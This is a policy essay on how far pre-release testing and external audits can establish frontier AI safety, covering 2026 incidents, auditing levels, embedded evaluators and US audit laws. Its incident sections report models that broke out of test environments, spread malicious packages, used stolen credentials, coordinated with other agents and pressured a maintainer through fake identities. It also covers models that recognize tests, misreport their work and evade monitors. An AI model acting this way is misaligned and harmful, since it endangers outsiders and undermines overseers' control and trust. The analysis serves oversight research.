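A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. A developer that finds a failure will usually retrain the model, which strictly speaking produces a new model with no trials. If the developer keeps retraining and rerunning the same test until nothing fails, the clean result partly reflects how well the model has adapted to that test.

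The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they usually are not. Testers seldom write 300,000 different problems, but they might write 3,000 and run each 100 times. If the model behaves the same way on every run of a problem, the developer has only 3,000 independent trials. The bound is then 1 in 1,000, which allows 10,000 failures a day. If behavior varies between runs, the bound is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

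The word "comparable" rests on a bigger assumption, that the test requests resemble the ones users will make. Attackers choose their requests deliberately. A jailbreak that turns up once in a million ordinary prompts may work nearly every time for someone who knows it, and that person can post it online. Testers also do not know what tasks people will give an agent that works alone for a day. The 2026 incidents illustrate both problems.

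### When the tests reached real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and announced three more cases on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

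All four of Anthropic's cases happened in exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public website that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

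AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise run 122 times with seven models between two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which was normal practice for measuring the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of those actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of that model's 43 runs as affected.

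In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. On July 28 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through the anonymity network Tor and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm. It had no system designed to monitor the exercise as it ran, and it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

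The test conditions explain part of this. Some runs had a misconfigured prompt that made the task look impossible within its limits. The public cannot use these models without their filters, and Anthropic found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents. But Mythos 5 also went outside the task's limits in some AISI runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

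The runs were not independent. One AISI agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

An average incident rate can mislead, as Anthropic's figures show. The company's first three incidents involved six runs among about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. A thousand runs drawn at random from that pool would have had a 96 percent chance of including none of the six. But four of the six were repeats of a single exercise, in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target each time. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The danger was concentrated in a few situations, so a test that included none of them would have missed it almost completely.

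Anthropic writes that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within bounds. It has since added one. It also calls building tests that accurately represent a model's behavior in use "an open research problem". Because Anthropic knows these models best, this admission counts heavily against the fourth premise.

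A clean record is also evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed any failures. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later tested one type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the PyPI attack because that reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

### Models that recognize tests

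Researchers worry that a model will behave well because it has recognized a test. Some models released in 2025 could already tell evaluations from ordinary use when asked. In 2026 this ability began to make safety test results hard to interpret.

After the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether eight models would attack outsiders in 100 simulated cyber exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

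The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as intended and respects its limits. This suspicion appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. GPT-6 Astra described the results it received as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, and it might be more careful on an internet it took to be real.

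GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but when it stopped short of one, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the limits of the task. With fewer obstacles, it might have gone further. And if each model made about 300 runs, as a rate of 0.3 percent suggests, a result of no attacks would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to about 1 percent.

The same researchers found that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching it. They recreated the July attack in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope, so a developer that relied on interviews would have passed it. But when it resumed the task, it attacked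 in every run. Even when its notes included an instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

### Effort, time and later changes

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full abilities, makes the model look less capable than it is. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power in tests changed both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. A determined attacker may use more computing power than the testers did. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so high scores can be misleading too.

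The length of each run makes this testing harder. Each run in Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours. At that length, 300,000 trials would take 3 to 10 million hours. To finish them in the 30 days that the June 2026 order allows, testers would have to run about 4,000 to 14,000 agents at once. A large developer might manage that, but an outside tester probably could not, and someone would still have to review the transcripts. By comparison, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has an initial eight weeks under its agreement with Anthropic to investigate four incidents that the company had already found.

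Under a voluntary system, outside testers may get no time to test a model before its release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

A good result can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone who downloads them can change the model too. AISI tested a promising safeguard for downloadable biology models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 it reported that the method worked but would not necessarily remain effective after fine-tuning.

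### The model OpenAI did not release

Tests before release can still give a developer enough reason to withhold a model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*).

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports the reasons for the decision that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave The Wall Street Journal. She said the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead, and sometimes used outside tools and services without asking when that might be unsafe.

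No American law required OpenAI to hold the model back. The company gave up a product that it had already prepared to sell, so the tests evidently had some influence on the decision. OpenAI had also tightened its process over the summer. It says it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it.

However, the standard Jain described is largely relative. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it was worse than its predecessor, presumably GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A model that is no worse than its predecessor can still be dangerous, just as a medical device that the FDA clears as equivalent to an older device can share the older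 device's faults.

### Which claims testing can support

Showing that a model is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. A few repeatable failures are enough to show danger, but a developer who wants to show safety has to rule out failures that nobody has thought to look for. The table ranks some common claims from best to worst supported.

| Claim | Can tests before release support it? | Main weakness |
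|---|---|---|
| This version behaved dangerously in this situation | Yes, if the failure is repeatable | The situation may be rare in real use |
| This version is no worse than the last one on these tests | Yes, if both faced the same conditions | The last one may have been dangerous, and the new one may be better at recognizing tests |
| The model lacks a given dangerous capability | Fairly well, if it falls far short despite strong elicitation | New tools, fine-tuning or more computing power |
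| It fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests of a given kind | Yes, with enough independent and representative trials | Attackers choose unusual requests |
| Its safeguards will stop determined attackers | Only against the attacks that testers tried | New jailbreaks, or theft of the weights |
| It will not take harmful actions on its own during long tasks | Not at present | Recognition of tests, and situations nobody tested |
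| It is safe | No | The claim has no limits |

A law could reasonably require evidence for the first four claims, and a developer that lacked it would be responsible for any delay. Wrenfield, for example, could repeat its trial with a hundred volunteers. If the law required proof of the last two claims, no developer could currently release a frontier model. For those claims, a regulator can only ask for a safety case whose assumptions are open to challenge, and then decide whether limited access, live monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model make the remaining risk acceptable.

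## What must an auditor see, and how sure can it be?

An auditor needs access to versions of the model that the public cannot use, the developer's test records and monitoring logs, and the staff who know where the problems are. With the best access that developers had granted by late 2026, an outside team could judge whether a company's safety reasoning was sound, but could not rule out that the company was hiding something important.

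Brundage and colleagues define frontier auditing as work in which outsiders rigorously check what developers claim about safety and security, and judge how well their systems and conduct meet the standards that apply. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Most outside testing falls short of this definition. In the paper's December 2025 survey of the field, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and those with more usually worked under confidential contracts.

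### The steps of an audit

Suppose Wrenfield, whose weapons trial was inconclusive, decides to rely on its safeguards and hires an auditor to check them. They first agree on which claims to check and what criteria to use. "Our filters are strong" is too vague to test, so Wrenfield instead claims that its filters block at least 99 percent of requests for help with dangerous microbes, even when skilled attackers write them. The criteria can come from Wrenfield's own framework, a law or industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, since a company that picks the test can pick one it will pass. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims.

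Next they agree on which models, records and staff the auditor may see, for how long, and who decides on requests for more access. An auditor often learns what it needs only after starting, so that last term can matter more than the original list.

The auditor would then attack Wrenfield's filters, read the logs to see whether staff actually ban users who keep trying to get around the filters, and ask engineers what worries them. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computer systems, already work like this. They look for failures nobody listed and combine small weaknesses into a serious one.

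The auditor must then judge what it found. If 30 of its 1,000 attacks succeeded, the filters blocked 97 percent and the claim is false. Whether 97 percent is good enough is a question for an adequacy assessment. Wrenfield may correct factual errors in the draft, but it should have no say over the conclusion.

The report states the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and recommends changes. It should also give the conditions under which its conclusions hold, so readers know when to stop relying on them.

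How an auditor follows up depends on how fast the subject of the audit changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews of governance and safety culture, a fresh review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Conclusions can also change during an audit. Anthropic was expected to revise its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review of the report and explained how the reviews differed.

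### What each kind of access is worth

| What the auditor can use | What it could establish about Wrenfield | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Whether the auditor's jailbreaks beat the filters today | What the model can do without filters, and what staff use internally |
| The model without safeguards | Whether it gives novices substantial help, if the auditor runs a large enough trial | Whether the filters and account bans would stop real users |
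| Internal records | Whether staff ran the tests as described and followed the framework | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company kept back |
| Staff | Which results worried people, and which tests they skipped | Whether their accounts are complete |
| Weights and training data | Whether the training material covered dangerous biology, and whether training rewarded deception | Much of what the weights encode, which researchers cannot yet read |
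| Continuous monitoring | Whether the system still matches the one the auditor examined | Failures that the monitors miss |

Developers have traditionally offered outsiders a nearly finished model to test. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weak procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every use of a model.

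Records are most useful when the auditor can choose which ones to read. Suppose Wrenfield's staff have run the model a million times and it misbehaved seriously in 20 of those runs. An auditor who reads 5,000 transcripts at random has about a 10 percent chance of seeing any of the 20. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to read about 139,000. If Wrenfield's monitors flagged half of the bad runs, an auditor with the monitoring records could go straight to those ten. If Wrenfield picks the 5,000 transcripts itself, finding nothing wrong in them is almost no evidence that the model behaved well in the other runs.

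The monitors need testing too. METR's *Updates* lists two such tests in 2026. In the first, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring and also found a number of vulnerabilities. One or two people with good access can evidently find real faults quickly, which suggests that more remained.

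Interviews with employees can lead an auditor to evidence it would not have thought to request. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots".

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

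- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development;
- behavior that neither developer nor user intended, including loss of control;
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model's weights;
- social effects that emerge from use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or help with self-harm.

According to the paper, the California and New York frontier laws leave out the last of these entirely. The researchers checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The four categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did no very significant harm. The framework deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, and much of it does not apply to models whose developers publish the weights.

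An audit can examine these risks more or less thoroughly, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so an audit at the highest level could establish that a company is dangerous.

| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
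| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | More confident findings on the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the fewest assumptions for granted | Can rule out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

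Each higher level generally takes more time and money, because the auditor checks things it would otherwise take on trust. In an AAL-1 audit of Wrenfield, the auditor might read the company's report on its weapons trial and test the model. For AAL-2 it might also get the raw results, interview the people who ran the trial and look at how managers decided to launch. At AAL-4 it would have to rule out that Wrenfield had run a second trial, got worse results and deleted them.

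That example shows why auditors cannot yet reach the highest level. The auditor would need proof that the records are complete, that it has seen every model, and that the version it tested is the one Wrenfield runs. No one has a reliable way to prove all this inside a company with thousands of chips and many versions of each model, especially without exposing the company's trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible.

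The paper counts METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging human efforts was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR could therefore assess the full argument, but Anthropic had supplied most of the evidence for it.

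Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. The public might learn little from an audit of such a claim, even if the auditor followed every step. Cotra would prefer outside investigators who work like scientists, who would form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as possible.

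This criticism is strong for loss of control but weaker for other subjects. An auditor can already check whether filters stop a given set of attacks, whether a server is well guarded, or whether staff ran the tests they described. Brundage and colleagues partly agree with the criticism, saying that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against. They also warn of an "expectations gap" known from financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A label such as AAL-1 could widen that gap if readers mistake it for a safety grade.

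### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work with company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

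The first substantial findings followed three weeks later. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because models that largely build their successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

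The private version of Anthropic's August report helps explain the disagreement. In public, the company described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but more reassuring than the full report, and an auditor limited to public documents could not have known this.

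In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank cannot remove its government supervisor after a bad report. METR's findings so far show that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but it has not yet had to do so over a finding that would stop a major release.

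This work looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR used extensive non-public data and examined how the company does research as well as what its models can do. But the November findings cover one kind of risk, and a full AAL-2 audit would cover the company's risks more broadly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The agreements that followed are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations, each assessing its own subject.

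| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls during training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward | One selected training run; a further assessment of monitoring is agreed only in preliminary form |
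| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) of at least one internal-only model, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI must approve the staff in advance and decides on every request for further access. Transluce says this access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI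 refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. If Apollo Research is right about the Hugging Face break-in, the worst problems can appear long before release, and this ban would keep Transluce from telling the public about them until OpenAI released the model.

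Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from rumors, but an employee's warning is most valuable when the company would rather not confirm it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how that limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

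Von Arx complains that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not fulfill Altman's promise, and says that Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI.

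OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles included time to fix findings before they are published. A short delay makes sense for an unrepaired security hole, because publishing it would help attackers. It makes much less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, who need to know before they rely on it.

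Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027 and Apollo's four months around March, so these pilots had little to show by early December 2026.

### Secrets and public confidence

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators access and lets them report reasoned conclusions. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's judgment instead of the company's.

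METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from the evidence.

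An earlier exercise went better. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. The difference may be due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are very valuable to competitors. But it may also mean that auditors can publish less of what they find when they look more deeply.

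Cotra thinks companies should accept more openness than this. Published evidence lets developers learn from one another's safety work, which is legally and socially hard to share privately. It also lets outside scientists join the discussion and exposes evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly.

One remedy, suggested by Brundage and colleagues, is to show some of the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, at the company and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An auditor that takes secrets off site becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. For material too secret to read even on site, Brundage and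 colleagues propose having an AI system summarize or analyze it, though the auditor would then need a reason to trust that system.

A second remedy is a public summary that justifies what it leaves out. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. In November, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo's agreement usefully lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These measures cannot replace the missing evidence, but they make it harder for a company to hide bad news by calling it a trade secret.

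The third is to give the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the results on internal-only models will at least reach people with authority over the company, though the committee is still part of the organization under review. Brundage and colleagues would also send full reports to regulators in some cases. A regulator with reports from several developers could compare them, notice when one company redacts what another publishes, and question the auditor about its reasoning. But it would also hold several companies' secrets, and would have to guard them at least as well as the companies do.

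## Who must be audited, and what must the audit contain?

Illinois is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit, starting in January 2028. California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 that deal with auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers, and licensed private bodies would also judge whether the very largest ones are safe enough. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Under all of these measures, a developer can release a model before an auditor has reported on it.

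### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From January 1, 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. According to the law firm Cooley, a company that later crosses the revenue threshold has 90 days to comply. The first reports will probably appear during 2028.

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Cooley says the auditor checks compliance with the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor of Wrenfield, the fictional developer with the inconclusive weapons trial, would not have to check whether the company reported its safety incidents on time. The auditor would still have to check that Wrenfield's framework covers the topics the law lists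 and that the company follows the framework.

The auditor must have relevant expertise and be free of certain conflicts of interest. The developer must provide all the necessary materials but can impose security and confidentiality rules. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than the assessors now working inside OpenAI, who need the company's agreement to see every document.

The audit report must describe whether the developer complied, recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The act does not define internal controls, but they include the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for the framework. An auditor would therefore have to find out whether the person in charge of safety at Wrenfield can delay a launch, or only advise the manager who wants to meet the launch date. This finding may be the most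 useful part of the report, because outsiders can rarely learn it from published documents.

The recommendations concern compliance rather than safety. An auditor could consider Wrenfield's weapons trial far too small and still correctly report that the company had followed its framework. Neither law firm's account mentions a rule requiring or forbidding the auditor to add a warning.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer itself decides what to redact to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the redactions and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

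State officials receive the redacted version too. DLA Piper finds no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to see the full report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so an attorney general who sued Wrenfield could probably obtain it through the court. But the attorney general would first need grounds for suing, and the best evidence might be in the passages Wrenfield removed.

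Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary advice, but it shows that developers have a financial reason to want mild reports, because a victim's lawyer could use a damning one to seek far more than the state's maximum penalties.

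### Auditors without a duty to hire them

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two acts, neither of which requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), the kind of private assessor that the FRONTIER Act would also use. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors.

Designation can still be useful. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system cannot easily tell which auditors are competent, and an official list narrows the choice. California's SB 53 already requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors, which Wrenfield could do more credibly if it hired a designated body. The same body could presumably carry out the Illinois audit if it met that state's rules on expertise and independence. But unless customers, insurers or other laws start to require audits, California's designated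 organizations could have few frontier developers to assess.

Virginia is only studying the idea. Its SB 384 directs state officials to evaluate the feasibility and impact of a system of IVOs, according to DLA Piper.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers later dropped the requirement. The companion bills S10373 and A11636 are later proposals. As of early December 2026, New York did not require audits of frontier developers.

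### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, separates the two kinds of audit that the Illinois act combines or omits. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large developers would also need a continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
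|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Revenue | Over $500 million a year | Over $50 million in three years | Over $5 billion in three years |
| Spending on AI development | No threshold | At least $1 billion in three years | At least $10 billion in three years |
| Main question | Did the company comply? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its framework, governance and safeguards good enough? |
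| Examiner | Independent third party | Independent third party | Licensed IVO, as well as the yearly auditor |
| Minimum frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending threshold to belong to a tier, and its affiliates' figures count. The three-year period moves forward every month. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts.

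These thresholds cover some companies that Illinois's do not. A start-up that had $100 million in annual revenue and had spent $2 billion on AI would need a compliance audit under the bill but not in Illinois. A start-up that had spent $3 billion but had only $40 million in revenue over three years would be exempt under both, even if its model were as capable as any on the market. Although revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an auditor, it doesn't reliably indicate whether the company's model is dangerous.

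The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The same restriction applies to the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model. This is odd, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

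If Wrenfield earns $600 million a year and has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, it is a large developer. Its auditor would have a right of access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Wrenfield could make the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. A ban on notes would make it much harder to compare thousands of test records, even if the auditor could see every one.

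The auditor would report whether Wrenfield had "substantially complied" with its framework, and would describe and explain any material deviations. Like the Illinois report, this report would assess the company's internal controls in detail. It would also list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, so readers could at least see whether the auditor had looked at test results or only at policies.

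Wrenfield would again pass easily under its present framework. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. If the Under Secretary required tests on novices to be large enough to detect a given effect, Wrenfield could no longer rely on 24 volunteers. The compliance audit's usefulness would depend heavily on whether the requirements were that specific.

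The bill is less clear about who would see the full compliance report. One clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Another lets the Under Secretary and the Attorney General obtain the redacted audit report on request. The first clause seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full report, but a developer's lawyers could argue that the second limits the first because it deals specifically with audits.

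### What a licensed assessor would do

A June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required large frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, according to DLA Piper. The July bill limits this requirement to very large developers. An IVO would assess the company's framework and governance, how it monitors risks, and how it responds to those it finds. The assessment would cover internal use as well as release, so Wrenfield could not avoid review of a dangerous model by restricting it to its own researchers.

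To get a licence, an organization would submit a plan covering its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it will keep up with new technology, and how it will check that developers fix problems. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation.

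That standard is very demanding, because nobody can currently show by testing that a model will not take harmful actions on its own during long tasks. If the Under Secretary read "ensure" strictly, no applicant would qualify. The duty to retain an IVO would then never begin, because developers' one-year compliance period starts only when the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take a client. An Under Secretary who wanted the system to work would have to accept plans that make adequate mitigation likely.

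An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records. The developer could impose only security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. The IVO could hire specialists for part of the work, such as a biosecurity laboratory to repeat Wrenfield's weapons trial, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

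Employees who know about a problem would have less help. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could use that route after a model escaped its controls. But the route would not clearly cover a report that a colleague hid test results from the IVO, the kind of problem an assessor most needs to hear about.

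The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable mitigation. In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rewards IVOs for reporting serious problems, but it may also lead them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

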